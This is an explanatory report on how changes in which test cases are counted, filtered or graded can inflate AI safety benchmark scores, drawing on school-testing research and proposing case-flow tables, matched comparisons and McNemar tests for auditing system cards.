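# How changes in the cases counted can inflate reported AI safety gains

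## How a safety score can rise when the model has not changed

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, test each new model for safety and publish the results at release. In much of this testing, they send the model requests it should not fulfil, such as a request for help making a weapon, and measure the percentage of cases in which it gives no harmful help. They then compare that percentage with an earlier model's. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests (a jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's refusals), while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

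A higher safety score often means that the new model behaves more safely, as most readers assume. But the score also depends on which cases the evaluators count. If the cases change between reports, the score can rise even though the model would answer any given request exactly as before. Researchers who study school tests have long worked on the same problem, and many of their methods apply here.

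### Benchmarks, graders and system cards

A safety benchmark is a collection of cases and a way of scoring them. A case is one test prompt, conversation or task that a grader can score safe or unsafe. Many cases are single prompts, but others are whole conversations in which a simulated user tries to steer the model gradually towards harm. For the conversations in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, policy experts wrote a persona, goals and tactics for each simulated user, and an older Claude model then wrote that user's messages. One set on covert influence campaigns has sixteen scenarios with ten conversations each, for a total of 160 cases.

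The grader may be a person, a fixed rule or another language model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports using language models as graders and defines its metric, "not_unsafe", as the share of cases in which the model produced nothing unsafe under OpenAI's policy. OpenAI now uses the term "safe completion rate", and Anthropic uses "harmless response rate". This report uses "safe response rate" as the common term for the share of counted cases in which the model gave no disallowed help. The denominator is the number of counted cases.

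Grading a model's replies for safety takes judgement. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, Fable 5.1 declined to give the injection dose the user wanted but described how to make an injection safer. Many replies like this discouraged drug use, but Anthropic's grader still flagged them for their procedural detail because the company deliberately grades this test conservatively. A different grader could reasonably have passed them.

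A model that refused every request would have a perfect safe response rate but would be useless. Developers therefore also report an over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model declines. Anthropic measures both rates across the same 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without any added instructions, Fable 5.1 had a safe response rate of 94.67% and an over-refusal rate of 0%, while the earlier Claude Opus 5 had rates of 96.34% and 0.09%. On cybersecurity cases in its coding tool, by contrast, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. A third common measure, the attack success rate, is the share of adversarial attempts, or of targeted behaviours, for which an attack produces unsafe output, so a lower rate is better.

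Developers run most of these tests themselves and publish the results in a system card, a document that accompanies a model's release. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, the same day it released the model. Outside groups also contribute, usually by agreement with the developer. For the Claude Opus 5.5 system card, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, summarised its tests of the model's ability to do AI research. Anthropic could then review and edit the summary, and METR signed off on the final version.

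Some outside groups test refusals directly. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants of one model, each with different safeguards. An early variant, with OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused them all. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout.

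A score therefore describes a model in a particular configuration. Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% without standing safety instructions and 99.53% on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site, where the company places such instructions before the user's message. That gap of almost five points is about twice the spread between the best and worst of the five Claude models that Anthropic compared without the instructions. Comparing one model's claude.ai score with another model's score without the instructions would show a gain or loss that didn't come from the models themselves.

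OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra calls the model "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios". The overview links to the fuller *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) but omits two cautions that appear there. In the card, OpenAI explains that it built the main test around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, so the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. It also warns that policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that readers should generally not compare the new scores directly with scores from earlier cards.

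### The score as a weighted average

The reason for OpenAI's warning about earlier cards is partly arithmetic. Suppose someone sorts the cases of a test into kinds, by policy area, say, or language, or difficulty. The overall safe response rate S is then a weighted average:

S = Σ w_k × p_k

Here w_k is the share of counted cases that are of kind k, and p_k is the model's safe rate on that kind. The sum runs over all kinds, and the shares add up to 1.

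In a hypothetical test, a model responds safely to 99% of blunt requests and 70% of disguised ones. If each kind makes up half the test, S is 0.5 × 99 + 0.5 × 70, or 84.5%. If blunt requests instead make up 80% of the test, S is 0.8 × 99 + 0.2 × 70, or 93.2%. The score rises by almost nine points even though the model is the same. A real improvement could also raise S to 93.2% with the mix still at half and half, if the model responded safely to 87.4% of the disguised requests instead of 70%.

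The composition effect is the part of a score change that comes from changes in the weight of each kind of case. The behaviour effect is the part that comes from the model responding differently to the same kind of case. The two often occur together, and separating them requires a formal decomposition that uses the weight and rate for each kind. A single headline percentage doesn't include those figures.

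### Four routes to a different mix

Filtering is the most common way a safety score rises without a change in the model. A team collects cases and then discards duplicates, broken prompts and requests whose harmfulness is debatable. Suppose a model responds safely to 80 of 100 cases, and a reviewer drops ten as ambiguous. If the model had failed eight of those ten, it now has 78 safe responses out of 90, or 86.7%. If it had failed only two, the score would have stayed at 80%. In general, if the original score is S, the filter removes a share d of the cases, and the model's safe rate on the removed cases is p_d, the score changes by d/(1 − d) × (S − p_d). The score therefore rises when the discarded cases were harder for the model than the rest. There is some reason to expect this of ambiguous cases, since OpenAI describes its tests on self-harm and violence, where no single message may reveal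 the user's intent, as especially challenging.

Retiring items between editions of a test changes the average by the same arithmetic. If a benchmark has five equal parts, on which a model's safe rates are 98%, 97%, 96%, 95% and 60%, the average is 89.2%. Without the hardest part it is 96.5%, and without the easiest it is 87%. Developers often retire tests for being too easy, which tends to lower an overall average. In the 2025 card, OpenAI wrote that it would soon stop publishing results for its standard set of disallowed requests because the set was saturated, meaning that recent models scored close to perfect and it no longer gave a useful signal. It told readers to expect lower scores on the harder replacement. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI dropped two more saturated tests, both for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Items can also be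 removed for technical reasons, and the score can then move either way. For example, Anthropic removed two tasks from a cybersecurity test because they broke in its new isolated test environment, and added seven others.

The denominator can change while every case stays in the test. Suppose a model faces 100 cases and gives 85 safe responses and 5 unsafe ones, while a separate filter blocks the other 10 requests before the model answers. Dividing the safe responses by all cases gives 85%. Dividing by only the answered cases gives 94.4%. Counting the blocked cases as safe gives 95%. All three methods are defensible because each measures something different, but switching between them can raise the reported score by up to ten points with no change in the model. The DeepLearning.AI article *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes a similar problem in capability tests. An older model,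 Claude Opus 4.8, answered some questions that Fable 5 refused. The testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that included the older model's answers and one that treated every refusal as a failure.

The mix of prompts can shift without anyone deciding to change the test. Suppose a company samples harmful requests from real traffic each quarter. In spring, 40% of the requests come from people deliberately trying to break the model, and the rest come from ordinary users. The model responds safely to 75% of the first group's requests and 95% of the second group's, so its score is 87%. By autumn the product has many new users, and people trying to break the model account for only 20% of the sample. The score rises to 91%, although the model handles each group's requests just as it did in spring.

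### A changed grader and training on the test

Two other sources of false gains look similar from outside but need different checks. One is a changed grader. If the old grader passed 85 of 100 responses and the new one passes 90 of the same 100, the score rises by five points even though the cases and responses are unchanged. In the formula, the measured p_k changes but the weights do not. A new grader can also be stricter. Anthropic, for example, counts partial help towards a harmful outcome as harmful in its new test on influence campaigns. The other source is training on the test, after which the model really does respond better to the benchmark cases, or to very similar ones, but improves little elsewhere.

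Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, offer a way to separate these problems. They treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability of success, which depends on the range of harmful requests, the definition of a successful attack, the conditions under which the attacker works and how repeated attempts are combined. They argue that comparing two rates makes sense if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each rate measures its own probability accurately (measurement validity). For example, nobody would accept a medical trial that compared three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under a new one, however many patients it enrolled.

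A changed mix of cases usually weakens conceptual coherence, because the two scores then describe different populations of requests. A grader that misjudges responses weakens measurement validity. Margins of error don't account for either problem, because they cover only chance variation. Anthropic reports Opus 5's safe response rate to within 0.16 of a percentage point, but the margin would be about as narrow for a score from a quite different set of cases.

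### What school testing can and cannot teach

Schools are a useful comparison because the people a test judges partly control whose scores count. A school that keeps its weakest pupils away on test day raises its average without any pupil learning more. *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025) analyses such systems by asking who holds whom accountable, by what mechanism, with which scores, for what purpose and with what unintended harm. The harms it lists include score inflation, coaching and triage, which means concentrating effort on the pupils most likely to move the reported figure. It also builds on earlier work showing that validity evidence gathered when little depends on a test's results is inadequate once officials use the scores for accountability. The same could be true of a safety test that engineers designed to find weaknesses and whose results later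 appear in a launch announcement.

If anything, an AI developer has more control over the test than a school does. A school's pupils normally take an exam that somebody else wrote, whereas an AI developer often writes the cases, decides which ones to keep, chooses the grader and publishes the result.

Developers can run an old model on both the old and new tests if they have kept it. Schools can't do this with pupils, because a pupil who took last year's test has since grown older and learned more. When Anthropic replaced tasks in its cybersecurity test, it reran three earlier models alongside the new one, which removed much of the comparability problem. This works only if the old model is the same version, and OpenAI notes that its comparison figures may come from later versions of a model than the one it tested at launch.

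Prompts also differ from pupils in having no interests. A pupil left out of a school's statistics may suffer by losing the school's attention, but carelessly deleting a prompt can harm only the people who rely on the score, because it makes the score misleading.

A score can end up inflated even if nobody meant to inflate it. Developers may change which cases they count because tasks break, tests saturate, or some prompts turn out to be badly written. They disclose many of these changes, and they publish unflattering results too. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a slightly lower safe response rate than for Opus 5. An auditor can establish that a score is inflated without knowing anyone's motives.

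To audit a reported gain, an auditor first lists the cases that each report counted. The auditor then compares the two models on the same cases, with the same grader, and adjusts for any change in the mix of harm categories. The next step is to check which cases were added because an earlier model had failed them, which were removed, what unit was counted, and which cases were blocked, skipped or left ungraded. Rates from real user traffic need separate treatment because no one fixes that population in advance. Finally, the auditor checks whether the gain also appears on an independent test.

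## Listing which cases each report counted

An audit starts with a case-flow table that tracks the cases in each report from when the developer collected them to when it calculated the score, with one column for the old report and one for the new. Medical researchers do much the same when they publish a trial, using a diagram that gives the number of patients who enrolled, dropped out and entered the final analysis, so readers can see whom the result leaves out.

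### The case-flow table

| Step | What to enter | Old report | New report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected | Cases written or sampled before any selection | | |
| Filtered out | Cases removed before testing, with a number for each reason | | |
| Run | Cases sent to the model, and responses per case | | |
| Graded | Cases that received a verdict, and the grader's version | | |
| Counted | Cases in the denominator | | |
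| Safe | Counted cases with a safe response | | |
| Category labels | Name and size of each category | | |
| Shared | Cases that appear unchanged in both reports | | |

Whenever the number of cases falls from one step to the next, the developer should be able to give a reason. A reviewer may have removed duplicates before the test, or a task may have crashed during it. The auditor should also note which model answered. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Claude Fable 5 sometimes handed over to an older model partway through. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the switch appeared in a separate log and not in the response, so anyone who graded the responses alone would have credited Fable 5 with the older model's work.

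The last row is included because two reports that each count 1,000 cases may have all of them in common or none.

Here is a filled example for a hypothetical developer whose score rose from 84% to 90%:

| Step | Old report | New report |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Filtered out | 50 duplicates | 50 duplicates, 100 ambiguous |
| Run | 950, one response each | 850, one response each |
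| Graded | 950 | 850 |
| Counted | 950 | 850 |
| Safe | 798 (84%) | 765 (90%) |
| Category labels | 8 categories | The same 8 categories |
| Shared | 850 | 850 |

The new report leaves out 100 ambiguous cases that the old one counted, so the auditor would ask how the old model did on them. If it failed 62, it responded safely to 760 of the other 850, or 89.4%, and the new model is hardly any better. If it failed only 16, its score on the other 850 is still 84%, and the whole six-point gain is real. The auditor can't tell from the table which of these is true, but can use it to identify the cases to ask about.

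### Evidence from schools

In the 1990s Texas rated its schools partly by the share of pupils who passed a state test. A good rating could bring money, and a bad one could eventually lead to closure. Between 1994 and 1998 pass rates rose by 8 to 20 percentage points, depending on the subject, and the Texas system became a model for the national No Child Left Behind Act of 2001. Choi's *Included To Be Excluded* reviews several studies that traced part of the rise to changes in who took the test.

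Haney (2000) found that Texas pupils improved much less on a national test that had no effect on school ratings. He also found that many low-scoring pupils vanished from high schools before tenth grade, when they would have taken the exit exam, and that official dropout records did not account for them. Heilig and Darling-Hammond (2008) studied one large urban district and also concluded that schools were keeping low scorers out of the tests, partly by exempting pupils in special education. These studies establish that weak pupils were missing from the results, but their evidence about why is weaker, because pupils also leave school or repeat a year for reasons unrelated to ratings.

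Classifying cases differently can have the same effect as excluding them. In Florida, disabled pupils' scores did not count towards a school's grade. Figlio and Getzler (2002) found that after the state introduced a new test, schools became more likely to classify low-income and previously low-scoring pupils as disabled, especially if the school was close to failing. The timing and the choice of pupils are consistent with schools trying to protect their grades, although the new test could also have revealed some real learning difficulties.

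Cullen and Reback (2006) came closer to testing motive. Texas changed the pass rate required for each rating from year to year, so they could estimate how much a given school would gain by exempting more pupils. Schools with more to gain were more likely to increase their exemptions. But the effect was moderate, and Choi points out that they did not find the same relationship for the number of exemptions. Cullen and Reback's measure of incentive also came from a model of how schools make decisions, which could be wrong.

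Choi measured this more directly. In 1999 Texas began to count the scores of special-education pupils when it rated schools. About 14% of pupils were in special education, and most scored far below their classmates, so schools with many of them stood to lose the most. Using records of every public-school pupil in the state, Choi compared schools that had different shares of special-education pupils before the reform. For each additional 10 percentage points in that share, the proportion of special-education pupils who took the test fell by about 7 points, or 12% to 13% of the earlier rate. At an average school, a special-education pupil in the bottom quarter by past results became 36% less likely to take the test, compared with 2% for one in the top quarter.

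Meanwhile, the average score of the special-education pupils who did take the test rose by about 0.1 standard deviations for the same 10 points. The exact size is less certain because scores had already begun to diverge slightly before 1999. The gain disappeared when Choi compared each pupil only with their own earlier results, so the change in who took the test explained all of this group's apparent improvement.

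Choi couldn't observe motive either, because schools made these decisions informally or in private, so he inferred it from the order in which pupils disappeared from testing. Texas also counted missed tests by reason, and its records showed that special-education exemptions jumped in 1999 while absences and exemptions for limited English stayed level. A case-flow table likewise needs a separate count for each reason cases were removed. If a developer reports only that it removed 150 cases, readers can't tell how many had broken prompts and how many had debatable ones.

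In 2001 Texas banned most exemptions for special-education pupils. It also introduced an alternative test that did not yet affect the ratings, and schools moved their low scorers onto it. Official exemptions fell to around 8%, but participation in the main test did not recover. An auditor who checked only the row for exemptions would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

Accountability also produced real gains. Choi cites Hanushek and Raymond (2005), Rockoff and Turner (2010) and Dee and Jacob (2011), among others, for higher test scores. Deming and colleagues (2016) followed Texas pupils into adulthood and found overall benefits for education and work, mostly at schools that had been at risk of the lowest rating. Choi's result concerns special-education pupils and is compatible with real progress among everyone else. Similarly, an auditor who discovers that a developer dropped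 difficult cases has reason to recalculate the gain, but the new model may still be safer.

### What recent system cards disclose

Developers already publish some of the information needed for the table, though the amount varies between tests in the same card. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic lists the changes to one cybersecurity test, in which an automated attacker tries to get offensive help from the model. Anthropic removed two tasks, added seven, switched to a newer model for the grader that looks for cheating, and settled on eight runs for each model. The list doesn't include the total number of tasks, so it doesn't show how much of the test is new. Seven new tasks would make up 35% of a 20-task test but only 3.5% of a 200-task test.

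For the multi-turn test on covert influence campaigns, the same card allows an auditor to fill in this much:

| Step | Earlier test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | Not given | 16 scenarios |
| Filtered out | Whole test retired | Not given |
| Run | Not given | 160 conversations, 10 per scenario |
| Graded | Not given | Not given |
| Counted | Not given | 160, if none dropped out |
| Category label | Influence operations and platform manipulation | Influence operations |
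| Shared | None reported | None reported |

Anthropic says that the new scenarios cover the old topics, such as networks of fake accounts, and add less obvious manipulation that looks like ordinary work, such as debugging code or editing copy. A new test can cover the same topics with different cases, so the auditor should assume that the two tests share no cases. The grading also became stricter. A model's score on the new test therefore can't be compared with any score on the old one.

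The notes under many of Anthropic's other results are much vaguer. Anthropic writes in the cards for both Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 that earlier models' results differ from previous cards "due to routine evaluation updates". This usefully discloses that something changed, but the change could be in the prompts, the grader or the number of responses. It can also be large enough to matter, since Fable 5's score on claude.ai rose by a percentage point between the two cards.

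Some updates are better documented. In the Claude Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic says it revised the test on tracking and surveillance so that the conversations would keep up with changing threats. Anthropic also ran a new set of election cases internally over the previous couple of launches before publishing results from it with Opus 5. Trial runs like these produce records an auditor would want, because the old and new cases are in use at the same time.

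OpenAI warns in the GPT-6 Astra card that readers should generally not compare its scores with those in earlier cards. For the table, the auditor should therefore take the old model's results from the new card wherever it includes them, and use the old card only to find out what changed. It also helps to record the date on which the auditor read each card, because a card can change after release. The Astra card's change log shows that OpenAI corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice, nearly three weeks after release because it had set up the test wrongly. On the same day, OpenAI announced that it had updated some of its alignment tests, and it added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix.

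Category labels can change while the cases stay the same. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) merged the "harassment" category into "hate" because the two overlapped, and renamed "violence" as "gore". It states that the second change affects only the name. Without that note, a reader comparing cards would think that OpenAI had dropped one test and added another. The reader might also confuse the old "violence" category with "violent illicit behavior", which is a separate row in the new table.

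The merger could affect an average. Suppose a test has nine equally weighted categories, and a model scores 80% on hate, 90% on harassment and 95% on each of the other seven. The average is 92.8%. If hate and harassment are merged into one category with a score of 85%, the average of the eight categories is 93.8%. The average rises by about one point even though every response is the same. OpenAI avoided this problem by reporting each category separately and giving three earlier models' scores on the merged one. The changes also didn't make the new model look better, since its score on gore fell from 0.867 to 0.703. But anyone who calculates an average from several OpenAI cards needs to allow for the merger.

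Keeping the old cases is the simplest way to make two reports comparable. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports reusing the refusal test from the Grok 4 card, a set of "several thousand" harmful prompts in six languages. That is a better start than a new test, but the table of refusal results has no column for Grok 4, although xAI includes one for deception and other behaviour. Readers have to find the earlier score in the Grok 4 card and trust that the grader, which xAI describes only as a separate model, hasn't changed. xAI also rounds Grok 4.20's rate of harmful answers to 0.00, which could mean anything from 0 to 14 harmful answers if there were 3,000 prompts.

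### Estimating a missing count

When a developer gives a score and a margin of error but no number of cases, an auditor can often work backwards. For a simple percentage with a 95% margin, the number of responses is roughly

n ≈ p × (1 − p) × (1.96 / m)²

where p is the score and m is the margin, both written as decimals. Anthropic gives Opus 5's safe response rate without standing safety instructions as 96.34%, plus or minus 0.16 points, which implies about 53,000 responses. For Fable 5.1 the figures are 94.67% and 0.73 points, which imply only about 3,600.

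Part of the difference arises because Anthropic pooled Opus 5's results with and without a "thinking" stage, in which the model reasons before it replies, whereas Fable 5.1 always uses that stage. Pooling two settings would account for a factor of two, but the gap is nearly fifteenfold. On claude.ai, where both models always use the thinking stage, the same formula gives about 28,000 responses for each. That is close to half of 53,000, as expected if the formula works.

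So the Fable 5.1 result without instructions probably comes from a much smaller sample. Anthropic may have used fewer prompts or fewer responses per prompt, or it may instead have calculated this margin differently. Fable 5.1 scored almost two points below Opus 5 on this test. If it was tested on only some of the prompts, and those were harder than the rest, part of the apparent decline could be a composition effect. The table is therefore as useful for checking reported losses as reported gains.

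Readers can also use scores reported without margins of error to estimate a test's size. In the extremism category of the GPT-5.5 Instant card, OpenAI gives four successive models scores of 1.000, 0.981, 1.000 and 0.943. If each model answered each case once, the smallest test that fits these scores has 53 cases, with one failure for the second model and three for the fourth. A test with 106 cases would fit equally well, but the newest model would then have failed six cases that its predecessor passed. A difference that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, yet OpenAI did not mark the change as statistically significant, so the test probably has 53 cases. At that size, each case changes the score by almost two percentage points, and a filter that removed three hard cases could eliminate the whole decline.

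These estimates are rough and depend on assumptions that only the developer can confirm. They also do not show which cases two reports have in common.

### What a report must disclose

To fill in the table without guesswork, an auditor needs at least the following from each report:

- the number of cases collected, filtered out, run, graded and counted, with a reason for every loss
- the number of cases in each category, and a note of any category that the developer merged, split or renamed
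- the number of cases kept, removed and added since the previous report
- the number of responses per case, and how the developer combined them
- the versions of the model and the grader, the settings, and any change in what counts as unsafe

The report should also state when nothing has changed. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether the test stayed the same or was changed without disclosure. xAI's sentence about reusing its refusal test is valuable for this reason, even without an exact count.

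None of the tests described above meets every item on the list. The gaps are mostly small, and developers already have the missing figures, because they need a list of cases and verdicts to calculate a score. If a developer adds only one thing to its report, it should be the numbers of cases kept, removed and added. Together with the total, these show how much of the old test remains in the new one, and so the most that changing the cases could have added to the reported gain.

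### Objections to disclosure

Developers have good reasons to keep test prompts private. A published set of working jailbreaks would help attackers, and some cases come from real users' conversations. Later models can also end up being trained on published test prompts, a problem researchers call contamination.

But a report can include everything on the list above without printing any prompts. In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, OpenAI gives the number of virology questions it used from SecureBio (350) without printing them, and describes them as "fully held-out". It also gives the size of its tests on laboratory protocols (108 questions) and gender bias (over 600 prompts). The card's main safety table has no such figures. It is hard to see how the number of extremism cases could help an attacker more than the number of virology questions.

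Detailed categories are a harder problem, because a list with a number beside each topic could reveal which topics get little testing. A developer could publish broad categories and give the detailed list to an outside reviewer.

Counts alone don't prove that two reports used the same cases. To show how many cases match, developers could publish a hash of each case, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from the text. Identical texts always produce the same hash, and it is practically impossible to reconstruct a long text from its hash. Anyone could then compare the lists of hashes from two reports and count the matches. If a developer published the hashes before testing a new model, others could also detect whether it swapped cases afterwards.

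Someone who has a prompt, or can guess it, can calculate its hash and check whether the prompt is in the test. Developers can prevent this by mixing a secret key into the calculation, as long as they use the same key for every report. Small edits are a bigger problem, since correcting one spelling mistake changes the hash and makes an old case look new. Each case also needs a permanent number so that an auditor can tell an edited case from a replacement.

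Keeping a test secret does not rule out contamination either, because the developer has the prompts and may train the model on very similar examples. Attacker models wrote the fixed set of jailbreaks that OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra. As a useful precaution, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker whose output it had not used for training. Reporting the score on each half separately would help readers judge how far the improvement extends beyond familiar attacks.

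If even hashes would reveal too much, a trusted third party could hold the full list of cases, including those the developer removed, and confirm the figures in the table. An outside group can own test material that a developer uses, as SecureBio does with its virology questions. The third party would need the right to publish a disagreement, because otherwise its approval would add little to the developer's own word.

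Counting cases and calculating hashes takes little effort, and a developer can automate both. Reconstructing the history of an old test may take more work if nobody recorded why cases were removed, so it makes sense to begin with the next report and fill in earlier ones where records exist. Running old models again on new cases takes considerably more resources, but none of the entries in the table requires it.

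## Comparing two models on the same cases

A matched comparison is the strongest check on a reported gain. An auditor gives two models the same cases, with the same settings and the same grader, and compares the results case by case. A change in the mix of cases then can't explain the difference. Education researchers needed a similar comparison in 2021, when many pupils missed school tests.

### Three measures for missing pupils

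US states cancelled their school tests in spring 2020 because of Covid-19. When testing resumed a year later, many pupils had moved away, had opted out or were learning remotely. Their absence could raise a school's average if they were among its weakest pupils, or lower it if they were among its best. Ho (2021), in *Three test-score metrics that all states should report*, proposed that states publish three extra figures alongside each school's results.

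The match rate measures how many pupils are missing. For fifth-graders in 2021, it is

match rate = (third-graders of 2019 with a comparable fifth-grade score in 2021) / (all third-graders of 2019)

Ho calculates the percentage of a school's third-graders who have fifth-grade scores two years later. This is more reliable than comparing the sizes of two fifth grades, since newcomers can replace the pupils who left. Some schools have high turnover every year, so Ho also calculates the rate for an earlier group and looks for a drop. If 90% of a school's third-graders from 2017 had fifth-grade scores in 2019, but only 63% of those from 2019 had them in 2021, the rate is 70% of its normal level.

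The fair trend compares the pupils who did take the test with similar pupils before the pandemic. Ho looks up the third-grade scores of the pupils tested in 2021. He then checks how pupils across the state who had the same third-grade scores in 2017 went on to do in fifth grade in 2019. In the simplest version, a straight line fitted to that earlier group gives the prediction:

expected fifth-grade score = α + β × third-grade score

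The average of these expected scores is the baseline. Suppose a school averaged 500 in 2019 and 505 in 2021, which looks like a gain. If its weaker pupils were missing in 2021, the expected average for those who remained might be 515, and the fair trend would be a fall of 10 points, from 515 to 505.

The equity check applies the same formula to the missing pupils. Ho calls the result a best case because it assumes that these pupils learned as much during the pandemic as earlier pupils had before it. He uses it to show how strong or weak the missing pupils were, not to estimate their current scores.

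All three measures apply to safety tests. The match rate becomes the share of the old test's cases that appear unchanged in the new one, and the fair trend becomes the change in the safe response rate on those shared cases. The equity check becomes the earlier model's safe response rate on the cases the developer has since dropped. An auditor doesn't need Ho's predictions, because the earlier model can answer the shared cases again.

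The hypothetical developer in the case-flow example reported a rise from 84% to 90% after dropping 100 ambiguous cases out of 950. The three measures distinguish the two explanations that the case-flow table left open:

| Measure | If the old model failed 62 of the dropped cases | If it failed 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Match rate | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| Change on shared cases | 89.4% to 90.0% | 84.0% to 90.0% |
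| Old model on dropped cases | 38% | 84% |

The difference comes from how hard the dropped cases were for the old model, as shown in the last row. They were much harder than the other cases with 62 failures, but no harder with 16.

The match rate can mislead when a test grows. If a developer keeps all 200 old cases and adds 800 new ones, the match rate is 100%, but the shared cases make up only a fifth of the new test. The auditor should then run the old model on the whole new test as well. Ho does something similar for schools, keeping every current score and adjusting the baseline. The auditor can also run the new model on the dropped cases, if the prompts still work. If the new model does badly on them too, the developer has removed a weakness from the test without fixing it.

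Ho warns that his measures work only if scores mean the same thing from year to year. US testers had discovered in the 1980s how easily that meaning can change.

### The reading anomaly of 1986

The National Assessment of Educational Progress tests samples of US pupils to track changes in what pupils know. In its 1986 results, reading scores for 9- and 17-year-olds had fallen too sharply since 1984 to be believable. Albert Beaton and Rebecca Zwick investigated the fall in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (1990). Many of the reading questions were the same in both years, but in 1986 they came in a different order, with different time limits and alongside different subjects.

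In 1988 the testers gave the 1984 and 1986 versions of the test to randomly assigned groups of pupils, so any difference in scores beyond chance had to come from the versions. Beaton and Zwick concluded that the changes to the test explained much of the apparent decline, and Beaton advised against changing the measure when measuring change.

The National Assessment has since kept a separate long-term series with stable booklets and procedures. When it redesigned that series in 2004, it gave both the old and new versions to separate the effect of the redesign from any real change in reading.

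The lesson of the anomaly for AI tests is that the instructions before the prompt, the time the model has to reason and the tools it can use need to stay the same, as well as the prompts themselves. If a developer wants to change any of them, it can run the old model under both the old and the new conditions.

But the old model has to be available. When Anthropic revised its tracking and surveillance test in June 2026, it had to leave out Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had withdrawn in response to a US export control directive. Running the old and new tests side by side before a model is withdrawn would avoid this gap. Keeping a few old cases as anchors would also help, but less.

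### Counting only the cases that changed

Once two models have answered the same cases, each case falls into one of four groups. Here is an example with 200 prompts:

| | New model safe | New model unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Old model safe | 166 | 4 |
| Old model unsafe | 12 | 18 |

The old model responded safely to 170 of 200 prompts, or 85%, and the new one to 178, or 89%. The gain of four percentage points comes entirely from the 12 newly safe and 4 newly unsafe cases, since the result was the same for both models on the other 184.

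The exact McNemar test, named after the psychologist Quinn McNemar, uses only those 16 cases. If neither model were safer than the other, each changed case would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test calculates how often 16 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 4:

p = 2 × [C(16,12) + C(16,13) + C(16,14) + C(16,15) + C(16,16)] / 2¹⁶ = 2 × 2,517 / 65,536 ≈ 0.08

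Here C(16,12) is the number of ways to choose 12 cases out of 16, and the 2 at the front covers equally uneven splits in the other direction. A split at least this uneven would happen about 8% of the time by chance. The result isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level, though it is some evidence of improvement.

The same four-point gain is stronger evidence when fewer cases change between safe and unsafe. With 8 newly safe cases and none newly unsafe, the p-value is about 0.008. With 40 newly safe and 32 newly unsafe, it is about 0.4. An auditor who had only the two percentages, and treated them as results from separate sets of 200 prompts, would get a p-value of about 0.23 in all three situations. Matching the cases removes the effect of a changed set of cases and usually makes the test more sensitive.

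Some cases change because language models don't always give the same answer to the same prompt. Running the old model twice on the same prompts shows how often this happens. If 15 cases change between those two runs, 16 changes between the old and new models are unremarkable, although they could still be informative if most go in the same direction.

The test also assumes that the cases are independent. Seven translations of one prompt may all change together, so counting them as seven independent cases would overstate the evidence. The test also doesn't account for how serious each case is. The 4 newly unsafe responses could include working instructions for a weapon, while the 12 newly safe ones involve mild insults, so someone should read the responses.

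Two models can get the same score while failing different cases. Anthropic tests whether models that control a computer refuse harmful tasks, and it used the same 112 tasks for the Fable 5.1 card as for the Opus 5 card. Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5 both refused 96 of the 112 (85.71%). They may have failed the same 16 tasks or 16 completely different ones. If the tasks were completely different, developers who switched from one model to the other would gain protection against 16 tasks and lose it against another 16. Publishing the numbers of newly safe and newly unsafe tasks would show how much the failures overlap.

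### What OpenAI found for GPT-5.5 Instant

OpenAI used the exact McNemar test in its card for GPT-5.5 Instant, comparing the model with GPT-5.3 Instant, its predecessor in production. As with GPT-6 Astra, the cases were ones that OpenAI's existing models handled poorly. The table gives the safe response rates:

| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | Change in points | Marked significant |
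|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.925 | 0.934 | +0.9 | No |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 0.927 | 0.957 | +3.0 | No |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 0.943 | −5.7 | No |
| Hate | 0.904 | 0.827 | −7.7 | No |
| Self-harm | 0.884 | 0.878 | −0.6 | No |
| Gore | 0.867 | 0.703 | −16.4 | Yes |
| Sexual content | 0.857 | 0.806 | −5.1 | Yes |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.845 | 0.810 | −3.5 | No |

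The only two significant changes are declines, and OpenAI reported both. It ran these tests without its wider safeguards, and says an additional filter is meant to stop graphic erotic content from reaching users. If nothing had changed, one of the eight categories could easily appear significant by luck, but the chance of two or more doing so would be only about 6%, assuming OpenAI used the 5% standard for each.

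The fall in sexual content is significant while the larger falls in hate and extremism are not, probably because of the number of cases in each test. A fall can't be significant at the 5% level unless at least six cases change, because even five changes in the same direction give a p-value of 0.06. The sexual content test must therefore have at least about 115 cases, since in a smaller test a fall of 5.1 points would be fewer than six cases. The hate test probably has fewer than 200, since with more than that a fall of 7.7 points would have been significant however the changes were distributed. If the extremism test has 53 cases, as its scores suggest, the fall there is three cases, and p is 0.25 if no others changed.

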